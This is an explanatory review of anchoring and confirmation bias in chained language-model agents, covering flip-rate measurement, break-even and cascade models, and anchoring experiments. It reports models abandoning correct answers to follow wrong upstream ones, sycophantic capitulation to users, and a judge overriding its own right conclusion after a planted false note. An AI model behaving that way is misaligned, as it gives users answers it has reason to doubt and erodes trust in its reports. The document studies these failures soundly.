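# Anchoring and confirmation bias in chains of language-model agents, and whether hiding earlier answers reduces them

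## What anchoring on another agent's answer means and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often work in sequence. One model reads some documents and reports a conclusion, and a second model continues from that conclusion with its own instructions. Each model, together with any tools it can use (such as a search engine, a database or somewhere to run code), is called an agent, and several agents in a row form a chain. The second agent anchors on the first agent's answer when it shifts its judgment toward that answer by more than the answer justifies as evidence. In confirmation bias, which is closely related, the second agent looks for, or gives extra weight to, whatever supports the answer it received. Psychologists found both biases in people decades before anyone built such chains. Most of the controlled experiments on agents date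 from 2025 and 2026.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose an investor wants to know how fast a company's income will grow next year and gives the work to three agents. The extractor copies figures from the annual accounts. The analyst uses those figures to make a forecast and explains the reasons for it. The reviewer reads the accounts and the analyst's forecast, then gives the final number.

The accounts show income of £48 million, up from £40 million the year before, but according to a note near the back, £6 million of that came from selling a warehouse. The extractor misses the note. Working only from the extractor's figures, the analyst calculates growth of 20% and forecasts another 20%. Anyone who found the note would use £42 million instead, calculate growth of 5% and forecast something close to that.

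The upstream agent answers first and the downstream agent receives its output, so the analyst is downstream of the extractor and upstream of the reviewer. The message from one agent to the next is the handoff. It can contain an answer, such as 20%, a rationale (the free-text reasoning accompanying the answer) and metadata such as the author's role. For example, each agent in the experimental chain of *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) gives a stance from −3 to +3 on a Taiwanese recall vote, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. The experiment varies how much of this the next agent receives.

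The reviewer's solo answer is the answer it would give from the same accounts without seeing the analyst's output, for example 5%. If it adopts the analyst's 20% instead, it defers, whether or not the analyst is right. A judge is an agent that scores another agent's work or gives a verdict on it. The reviewer would be a judge if the investor asked it only whether the forecast was sound. In multi-agent debate, answers travel in both directions, as several agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Masking means withholding some or all of the upstream output from the downstream agent, including the answer, the rationale, the author's identity or selected messages.

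### The two biases in people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune, and the participant said whether the true figure was above or below the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate. Although the wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink this gap. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but not far enough.

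Anchoring is movement toward a number beyond what the information it carries justifies. Everyone could see that the wheel was random, so any movement toward its number was too much. The analyst's 20% carries some information, so a reviewer that moved from 5% to 6% after reading it might be behaving sensibly. How far the reviewer should move depends on how reliable the analyst is and whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

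In the classic experiment on confirmation bias, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students proposed other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos, proposed triples that obeyed the guess, heard "yes" every time and announced the wrong rule. Six were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The successful six had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, while the others had tried fewer than four. The six were also far more likely to try triples that broke their own earlier guesses.

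In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the work that followed, Nickerson (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to "existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Of these, the last best describes a forecast that an agent receives in a handoff. Nickerson found that people show this bias even for hypotheses in which they have no stake.

In the accounts example, if the reviewer reads every page it would have read anyway, finds the note about the warehouse and still forecasts 12%, the analyst's figure has moved its estimate, which is anchoring. If the reviewer instead looks for new contracts and rising orders, finds a few and never opens the note, the figure has changed what it searched for. If it opens the note but dismisses it as immaterial, the figure has changed how it weighed what it found. The last two cases are confirmation bias. The final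 number alone is not enough to tell the three cases apart, so one also needs a record of the agent's steps.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study judges that could run code and query databases. It compared each judge's run with and without a false note that an expert had already settled the verdict. When the verdict reversed, the judge sometimes stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note and sometimes invented support. In other cases it investigated much as before, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it. The paper classifies all three patterns as confirmation bias. Under Nickerson's definition, the last looks like plain deference, because the judge's search had hardly changed.

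Anchoring and confirmation bias are also hard to separate in human psychology. The influential selective accessibility model, described in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, holds that people who compare an anchor with the truth selectively seek information that fits the anchor. That would make anchoring a product of confirmation bias, but later experiments have produced evidence against the model, so the overlap is only a possibility. Work on language models also uses the term "confirmation bias" more broadly. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, apply it to questions whose wording presupposes an answer, such as a request for the proven health risks of the flavouring MSG, where no earlier agent is involved.

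### Sycophancy, conformity and inherited error

A model that drops a right answer because the user disagrees is sycophantic. It is responding to pressure from the person it serves, whereas a handoff comes from another agent with no wishes to satisfy. There is reason to doubt that a model's sycophancy score predicts its behaviour in a chain. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested ten models on moral questions, with user messages that either asserted the opposite verdict or merely challenged the answer. The average rank correlation between the two kinds of message was −0.01, so which models gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to which gave way to a challenge. If susceptibility transfers that badly between two remarks by the same user, I would not expect it to transfer well to a message from another agent.

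Conformity is going along with a group. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, trace the idea to Solomon Asch's 1955 work on unanimous groups and test it by showing a model the answers of six simulated peers. A reviewer that sees only one analyst's answer faces no majority. Even when there is a group, the presence of peers may matter less than the word "conformity" suggests. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small open models, replacing the peers with six unattributed lines stating a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers. That figure fell to 57.4% when the lines were labelled "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and rose to 79.4% when they were attributed to an expert panel. Much of what benchmarks record as conformity therefore seems to be a response to the asserted answer itself.

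Error propagation is the hardest of the three to distinguish from bias, and the accounts example contains both. The analyst's forecast of 20% was wrong, but it followed correctly from the extractor's figures, which were all the analyst had. The reviewer had the accounts, including the note, so if it repeats the 20%, it has overlooked evidence available to it.

In a middle case, an agent has the evidence but lacks the skill to use it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, separated this case out by looking at problems where the upstream answer was wrong and the downstream agent, GPT-4o mini, had its own evidence. On four tests, the agent followed the error in 61% to 95% of these problems. Most of the time, it could not solve the problem alone either. The cases in which it could, but copied the error anyway, made up only 6% to 23%. The message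 displaced a right answer only in this smaller group, which a plain count of copied errors would not distinguish from the rest.

### The with-and-without design

Agreement with an upstream answer is weak evidence of bias. Two agents that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, and so agree, on at least 80% of cases, even if neither sees the other's work. Copies of the same model reading the same accounts will also tend to miss the same footnotes, which increases agreement further. Some agreement also occurs because the downstream agent learns something true from the upstream answer.

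The remedy is to run the same agent on the same evidence twice, once with the upstream answer and once without, and compare case by case. A harmful flip is a correct solo answer that becomes wrong once the upstream answer is in view. A helpful flip goes the other way. Here are invented results for the reviewer on 100 companies:

| | Right with the analyst's answer | Wrong with the analyst's answer | Total |
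|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 66 | 9 | 75 |
| Wrong alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Each rate has its own denominator. Write t for the true answer, a₀ for the solo answer and a₁ for the answer with the handoff. Then:

- harmful flip rate = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t) = 9/75 = 12%
- helpful flip rate = P(a₁ = t | a₀ ≠ t) = 10/25 = 40%

The rise in accuracy from 75% to 76% understates the influence of the analyst's answer, because 19 verdicts changed. A single flip rate of 19% is also inadequate because, as Huang and Zhang object, it counts corrections and capitulations alike. The two rates and the solo accuracy s together give the net effect on accuracy: (1 − s) × helpful rate − s × harmful rate, here 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.12 = +0.01. The better an agent is alone, the more each percentage point of harmful flipping lowers its accuracy.

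Real results can look much like this. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 150 database queries with and without an upstream message. Without the message, it got 58 right and 92 wrong. With the message, 12 of the 58 became wrong and 14 of the 92 became right, a net gain of two queries.

Flip rates depend on which cases are counted, so they are hard to compare across experiments. Suppose the analyst was wrong in 18 of the 75 cases the reviewer could solve, and all nine harmful flips fell among those 18. The harmful flip rate is then 12% of all solvable cases but 50% of the cases in which the analyst was wrong. Gong and colleagues divide by all the solvable cases. Brown and colleagues' note always contradicts the judge's own verdict, so every case in their denominator contains a wrong answer, and we should expect higher rates. Qu and colleagues point out that comparing the harmful rate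 with the helpful one is also risky, because the questions a model gets wrong alone are probably harder.

Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so cases counted as "right alone" after one run will include some that were correct by chance, and a few of these will turn wrong on a rerun even if nothing has changed. Brown and colleagues therefore take the majority of three runs on each side of the comparison, and Gong and colleagues call a case solvable only if the agent gets it right in at least two runs out of three.

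In some experiments, the model answers first and then reconsiders in the same conversation, and reconsidering can itself change the answer. Hu and Qu found that asking a model to double-check turned 10.3% of correct answers wrong, and that six neutral reminder lines that asserted no answer turned 19.7% wrong. Without such controls, researchers would attribute these changes to the upstream answer.

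All of this measures influence, which is not necessarily anchoring in the strict sense. If the analyst were right 95% of the time and the reviewer 75%, always deferring would make the reviewer abandon a few correct answers but would still be a good policy. One way to address this is to use a random anchor, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel of fortune in 1974. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and in one condition added a "prior score" drawn at random from below 3.99. The score was unrelated to the quality of the text, so it should not have changed an independent judge's average grade, but seven of the eight models gave lower grades with it. However, Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin, whereas the prompt presented the random score as a genuine earlier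 evaluation, so it was reasonable to give it some weight.

### Why designers pass answers along

Despite the risk of anchoring, designers let agents see upstream answers mainly because those answers are often useful. On a reading-comprehension test, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini scored 63.6% with the passage alone and 86.8% with the passage and the upstream message. Sharing finished work also means the next agent doesn't have to repeat it. Sometimes an earlier answer is passed on without anyone deciding to share it. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that in systems that revise a text repeatedly, an earlier score can stay in the material that the judge reads next time.

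According to Gong and colleagues, designers also tend to regard the handoff as a cross-check with no downside. They expect the downstream agent to benefit if the upstream agent is right and to fall back on its own evidence if the upstream agent is wrong. That fallback requires the downstream agent to be able to disregard a wrong answer after reading it.

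## Theory: when following an earlier answer helps and when it harms

In decision theory, extra information cannot lower people's average success if they weigh it correctly and are free to ignore it. Gong and colleagues use this result, which goes back to David Blackwell and Ronald Howard, as a benchmark. An agent that does worse on average with a message than without it should have ignored the message. Doing better with the message is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the agent could still have gained more from it.

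### A break-even condition

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the upstream agent is right with probability p, the downstream agent working alone would be right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Let g be the share of the downstream agent's wrong solo answers that a right upstream answer corrects, and h the share of its right solo answers that a wrong upstream answer overturns.

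| Upstream answer | Solo answer | Share of cases | Effect of showing the upstream answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | pq | None |
| Right | Wrong | p(1 − q) | A share g become right |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − p)q | A share h become wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | None |

Change in accuracy = p(1 − q)g − (1 − p)qh

The helpful flip rate is pg and the harmful flip rate is (1 − p)h, so the formula separates the upstream agent's reliability (p) from how the downstream agent reacts to it (g and h).

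An experiment on a single handoff gave q = 0.8, g = 0.30 and h = 0.18. With these values, showing the upstream agent's answer raises accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points if that agent is right 80% of the time, but lowers it by about 2.2 points if the agent is right 60% of the time. Gains and losses cancel when the upstream agent's accuracy is p = qh / (qh + (1 − q)g), which is about 0.71.

The condition is easier to interpret in odds. Showing the answer helps when

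p/(1 − p) > (h/g) × q/(1 − q).

If the downstream agent is as easy to mislead as to correct, h/g is 1 and the upstream agent must be more accurate than the downstream agent to help. In the example, h/g is 0.6, so a somewhat less accurate upstream agent still helps. The upstream accuracy required rises as the downstream agent improves. With the same g and h, a downstream agent that is right 90% of the time on its own needs an upstream agent that is right 84% of the time.

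An agent that knows p and q, but can't tell whether a particular upstream answer is right, should always follow when p is larger and never follow when q is larger. Always following changes accuracy by p − q, which is a gain of 10 points when p = 0.9, but the agent in the example gains only 4. When p = 0.6, never following would leave accuracy unchanged, but the agent loses 2.2 points. The same habits therefore make it follow too rarely when the upstream agent is more accurate and too often when it is less accurate, and only following too often is anchoring.

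Even where the handoff helps, the pair may do worse than the upstream agent alone. With p = 0.9, the downstream agent ends up at 84%, so the designer would do better to drop it. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, found this pattern in 48 pairs of open models, with each model reviewing the other's full answers. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's math answers, it scored 33.2 points higher than Llama alone but 6.4 points lower than Qwen alone. Review beat the more accurate of the two models working alone in only 9 of 96 pairings.

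Zhang and Shrestha split their results by which model was right when answering alone, which gives h directly. When the reviewer had been right and the other model wrong, the final answer was wrong 60% of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model and 83% if it was the weaker, both far above 0.18. In one example, the models had to count the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama listed primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when working alone, but as reviewer it wrote down the correct limit of 31, copied Llama's list anyway and answered 10. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so h may well be lower in stronger ones.

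The zeros in the table are approximations. Gong and colleagues found that 250 of 279 harmful flips followed a wrong upstream answer, so the formula misses about a tenth of them. The formula also assumes that g and h stay fixed when p changes, but a better upstream agent may make more convincing mistakes. One could test this assumption by estimating g and h with one upstream agent and using them to predict the change in accuracy with another.

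### When both agents make the same mistakes

Independence is least plausible when the agents are copies of one model. Let c be the share of cases in which both would be wrong. Then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − q − c)g − (1 − p − c)h

Raising c reduces the share of cases where the upstream answer could help and the share where it could harm by the same amount. Since g is larger than h in the example, the benefit falls faster than the harm. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 4% of cases, and the handoff would raise accuracy by 1.9 points. If both are wrong in 12% of cases, the gain is 1.0 points. If they always fail together, there is no gain, because they never disagree. Raising c from 4% to 12% also raises the upstream accuracy needed to break even from 71% to about 75%.

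Correlation also makes agreement less informative. On a yes-or-no question, two independent agents that are each 80% accurate are right 94% of the time when they agree. If their errors are correlated, so that both are wrong in 12% of cases, the figure falls to 86%. A reviewer that treats a copy's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In *Do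 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and some Claude models shared confident wrong answers on hard science questions more often than chance would predict.

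These agreement rates measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They are not enough to calculate the correlation c, which has to be estimated from the full record of right and wrong answers. That estimate is useful for predicting a panel's accuracy. For panels of copies of one judge, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used the correlation to predict accuracy to within 0.02.

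Copies of the same model may also be more likely to accept each other's errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to medical questions about images without being told which model had written them, and every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors. The cause could be shared blind spots, which would raise c, or a preference for a familiar style of answer, which would raise h. Either could also explain the result in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, where agents repeated the upstream stance 76% of the time if it came from the same model and 53% if it came from a different one.

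### Information cascades

With more than two agents, each can behave sensibly and the group can still leave most of its evidence unused. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, and each person has one private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person infers that tip, finds that it cancels their own, and falls back on the initial preference for A. Everyone after them reasons the same way, and all 100 eat at A.

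Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached the same idea independently. In their simplest model, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability r, and sees earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Suppose r is 0.8:

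1. Ann's evidence points to yes, so she answers yes.
2. Bob can work out what Ann's evidence was. If his agrees, he answers yes. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he answers yes.
3. Carol's evidence points to no. She knows that Ann had evidence for yes and that Bob probably did. Taking all of this together, the odds in favour of yes are (1 + r)/(2 − r), or 1.5 to 1, so she answers yes as well.
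4. Dan realises that Carol would have answered yes whatever her evidence was. Her answer tells him nothing, which leaves him in exactly her position, and he answers yes too.

From Carol onward, the agents are in an information cascade, in which each agent's answer no longer depends on its own evidence. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out, and Carol would have answered from her own.

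With r at 0.8, the first two answers start a correct cascade 72% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time. However long the line becomes, later agents are right only about 86% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent working alone. If they could see one another's evidence, the majority of 11 pieces would be right about 99% of the time. Sharing evidence makes no difference until a cascade starts, but then it matters a great deal, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating and eventually outweighs an unlucky start. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that, for any r, seeing only answers gives less than half the improvement of sharing evidence.

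Banerjee gives an early argument for masking. Each person who follows the crowd deprives everyone behind them of a piece of evidence. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Those few would lose some help, but everyone after them would have more independent choices to learn from.

The order in which agents answer also matters. If the first agent is even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second should copy it whatever its own evidence says, and the chain's answer then depends only on the first agent's evidence. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. A designer who puts the strongest model first reverses that order and risks having the later models copy it.

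Chains of language models differ from this cascade model in important ways. Agents in the model answer yes or no, and cascades usually disappear when agents can give any number on a scale, because small differences in evidence then change the answer. A numerical forecast therefore conveys more about an agent's evidence than a yes-or-no verdict does. The model also gives each agent independent evidence, whereas a reviewer and an analyst may be reading the same accounts. A rationale shares evidence imperfectly, because its author chooses what to include and cannot mention what they missed, such as the note about the warehouse.

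Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested whether early choices steer later ones. Agents built on 13 models saw the titles of 48 invented songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations the agents worked in isolation, and in others each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Isolated agents of a given model produced nearly the same ranking each time, while populations that saw the counts diverged from one another. Among 720 agents who saw the counts, the recommendations of the first 30 predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the titles were in random order, and for all 13 when the most popular came first. The models were also less able to recover from a bad start than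 people in an earlier experiment of the same design.

Cascade theory predicts this sensitivity to early choices, but the sensitivity does not show that the agents were reasoning like Carol. There was no correct song, and Hashemi and colleagues did not measure how informative each agent's own judgment was. Single handoffs give a cleaner test. In the theory, an agent that disagrees with one equally accurate upstream agent should at most toss a coin between the two answers, and it should keep its own answer if the upstream agent is weaker. The stronger reviewers studied by Zhang and Shrestha lost 60% of their right answers when the other model was wrong. Nobody had told them that the other model was weaker, but even with a coin toss they would have lost only half. Another test would be to show agents in a cascade one new piece of public evidence. If the cascade is rational, this should often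 change the next answer, because rational cascades are fragile.

### Averaging, and how an error fades along a chain

A different family of models drops the assumption of rational inference and treats opinions as numbers that agents average. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, agent i gives a fixed weight Wᵢⱼ to each agent j, and the weights add up to 1:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

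Under mild conditions everyone ends up with the same opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull toward each agent's own starting point, whose strength depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0)

If λ is below 1, disagreement usually persists. Researchers in this field often call the pull toward xᵢ(0) "anchoring", which is nearly the opposite of anchoring on somebody else's answer.

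A chain is a simple case. Suppose each agent gives weight w to the view it inherits and 1 − w to its own reading of the evidence, rₖ:

yₖ = w yₖ₋₁ + (1 − w) rₖ

If we run the chain twice and change only the first agent's answer, the agents' own readings are the same in both runs and cancel when we subtract one run from the other. The remaining difference is multiplied by w at each handoff, so an initial difference of d becomes wⁿd after n handoffs. In the accounts example, the analyst forecasts 20% where a careful reading gives 5%. With w = 0.4, successive reviewers who all read the accounts correctly would forecast 11%, then 7.4%, then about 6%. With w = 0.9, the third reviewer would still forecast about 16%. Agents that cannot see the accounts have no reading of their own, so w is 1 and the error never shrinks.

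If the errors of the two views are independent and average zero, with variance U for the inherited view and V for the agent's own, the most accurate combination gives the inherited view a weight of w = V/(U + V). When the views are equally reliable, this means equal weights. If the inherited view's typical error is twice as large as the agent's own, its best weight is one fifth, and if the errors also have a correlation of 0.5, its best weight is zero. Anchoring in the strict sense means using a larger w than the most accurate one.

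A constant w fits the data only roughly. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, a shift shrank by factors of 0.61 and 0.74 at successive handoffs, and agents made larger corrections when the inherited stance was further from their own reading. However, the average correction rose only from 0.128 at one step of disagreement to 0.222 at three or more, whereas under a constant w it should at least have tripled.

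Researchers have also fitted the averaging equations to conversations between models, with mixed results. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the equations fitted DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 closely but Mistral Large poorly. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to early rounds of discussion and could predict much of what happened in later ones. But in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) studied discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents and found almost no pull toward starting opinions, whose weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull toward one opinion shared by every copy of the model improved the fit, cutting the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts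 and the method of scoring opinions may account for part of that shared pull.

If the shared pull is real, a fading error is less reassuring than the reviewers' forecasts suggest, because the chain returns to whatever its agents would have concluded without the upstream answer. That conclusion is true only if the agents read the evidence correctly, and it may just be the model's default opinion. Fixed weights are another idealisation, because a language model's response to a message surely depends on the message's content. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the messages an agent can see from the influence they actually have.

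### A hidden belief in each agent

Agents in real discussions can reach higher probabilities than averaging would allow. If three agents give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, averaging cannot take any of them above 0.6. In one discussion reported in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), the highest probability any agent gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

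To explain this, they suppose that each agent has a hidden belief bᵢ that keeps pulling on its stated opinion:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + α Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)) + βᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ(k))

The sum runs over the agents whose answers agent i can see, α is the strength of their influence, and βᵢ is the strength of the hidden belief. Setting βᵢ to zero gives DeGroot's model, and setting bᵢ equal to the agent's first answer gives Friedkin and Johnsen's. An opinion can rise above every agent's starting point if a hidden belief is higher than all of those starting points.

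Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. The copies sat in a ring, and over five rounds each one saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. They ran ten cases three times each, with three different models. Nobody can observe the belief bᵢ directly, but the change in opinion from one round to the next is a linear function of α, βᵢ and the product βᵢbᵢ. Pokharel and Dantu estimated these three quantities by least squares, then divided the product by βᵢ to get bᵢ.

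A model with more free parameters always fits past data at least as well, so the important test was predicting a run left out of the fitting. For Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden-belief model explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes in the left-out runs, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than averaging (8% against 10%), and for gpt-oss-20b its predictions were worse than guessing the average change. Llama was also the only model whose probabilities regularly rose well above their starting range, by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs. A strong hidden belief need not be accurate, since Llama gave the correct diagnosis least often, at 43%.

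That is weak evidence for hidden beliefs in general, and confidence can rise for other reasons. Three agents with independent evidence, each 60% sure of the same yes-or-no answer, should be about 77% sure once they pool it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate this way, with each agent treating its neighbours' answers as new evidence and updating by Bayes' rule. Copies of one model that have read the same symptoms have little independent evidence to pool, so the extra confidence would be a mistake. Other models of debate add erroneous memories or weight an answer according to who gave it. Repetition might matter too. Every revision in the experiment followed a neighbour's answer, so the fitted belief also includes any change that comes from simply answering again. Having the agents revise alone for five rounds would separate the effect of repetition from that of the neighbours' answers.

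*Silent Dissent* (2026) took a more direct approach by examining the internal activity of agents that gave in to their peers on questions needing an intermediate fact. When these agents began their second answer, their internal activity still represented the fact they had originally relied on. This held in all four models even when the researchers removed the agent's earlier answer, so the agent was not just rereading it. The study describes this as a represented premise rather than a belief, and nobody has yet checked whether the values of bᵢ recovered from a discussion match anything inside the model.

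## Experiments on a single model given an anchor

Before experimenting on chains, researchers tested whether a number in the prompt shifts a single model's answer. In an early experiment from 2024, Lou and Sun gave GPT models questions with hints, some stated as facts and others as an expert's opinion. The answers shifted toward the hints. Telling the models to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), to reflect, or to ignore the hint was not enough to prevent this. Lou and Sun concluded that a model should be given hints from several directions, so that no single one dominates. However, an expert's opinion is evidence, so some movement toward it would be sensible.

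Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, borrowed their designs more directly from psychology. They had DeepSeek-R1 draft questions, which people then filtered and checked, leaving 100. Sixty use a two-step procedure like Tversky and Kahneman's. For example, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question. In one, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114, then answers a question about the weight of a pelican.

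For the two-step questions, the size of the effect is the anchoring index:

index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 80 and 180 and the median answers are 100 and 144, the index is 44/100, or 0.44. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a model that repeats the anchor scores 1. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times per anchor and counted it as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% in the answer.

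By this standard, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was anchored on 61% of questions, GPT-4o mini on 37% and GPT-4o on 27%. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were anchored least often, DeepSeek-R1 on 25% of questions and Qwen3-235B on 22%. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself helps, because DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on only about two fewer questions in 100 than GPT-4o, and the models differ in many other ways.

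The type of anchor mattered more. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 33% of the two-step questions but only 5% of the slot-machine ones, possibly because asking whether a quantity is above or below 2,500 implies that 2,500 is a reasonable guess, whereas getting 2,500 from a slot machine does not. Huang and colleagues used absolute values in their index because a few answers moved away from the anchor, so their totals may count some shifts in the opposite direction as anchoring.

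### Current models and the source of the number

The most recent results are in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang asked six model configurations 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Jhang's index uses logarithms, so it compares ratios rather than differences, but 0 and 1 mean the same as before.

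With random anchors, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In Jhang's planned significance tests for random anchors, neither Sonnet nor gpt-oss-120b showed a significant effect. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash had answered too many questions correctly in a pilot, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. The anchors may have had little effect on them simply because they could recall the answers instead of estimating.

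Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that current models still respond strongly to a number or opinion when its source seems informed. For each of 32 everyday decisions, the models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person involved. Labelling an option as the status quo or the default had no confirmed effect when the prompt explained that the label was random. When an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended an option, every configuration's estimate varied with the recommendation by more than 5 percentage points. A handoff from another agent is much more like the adviser's recommendation than the random label.

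In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found anchoring in simulated price negotiations. They told seller agents to use the anchoring effect, and models were influenced much as people are. Jhang notes that reasoning models were less susceptible in these negotiations too. However, an opening price signals something about what the seller will accept, so a buyer may have good reason to respond to it. The benchmark AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. It also varies how the anchor enters the prompt.

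### Asking a model to resist

Huang and colleagues tried six remedies on two small models, and most had little effect or made anchoring worse. Without a remedy, Llama-3.1-8B was anchored on 35% of questions. The figure was 37% when the model was asked to think carefully, 38% when it made a second attempt at the answer, and 51% when it was given helpful background knowledge. The best remedy, which had the model set out a standard for its thinking before it answered, cut the figure to 25%. With the same remedy, Qwen2.5-7B went from 40% to 41%.

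Jhang asked each model for five estimates instead of one, each with a weight, and averaged them. This might dilute an anchor if the model considered real alternatives. The method cut Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. All five estimates came from a single response, so later ones could depend on earlier ones.

A model may also overcorrect. Jhang gave models 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In a separate call, the prompt revealed that an outcome had happened, told the model to set this aside, and asked for a prediction from the situation alone. If knowledge of the outcome had leaked into the prediction, the probability of that outcome should have risen. It fell on average in the four configurations that Jhang tested for this, including by about 2 points for Gemini 3.8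 Flash with low reasoning effort and 4 points with high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave probabilities 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside than with it.

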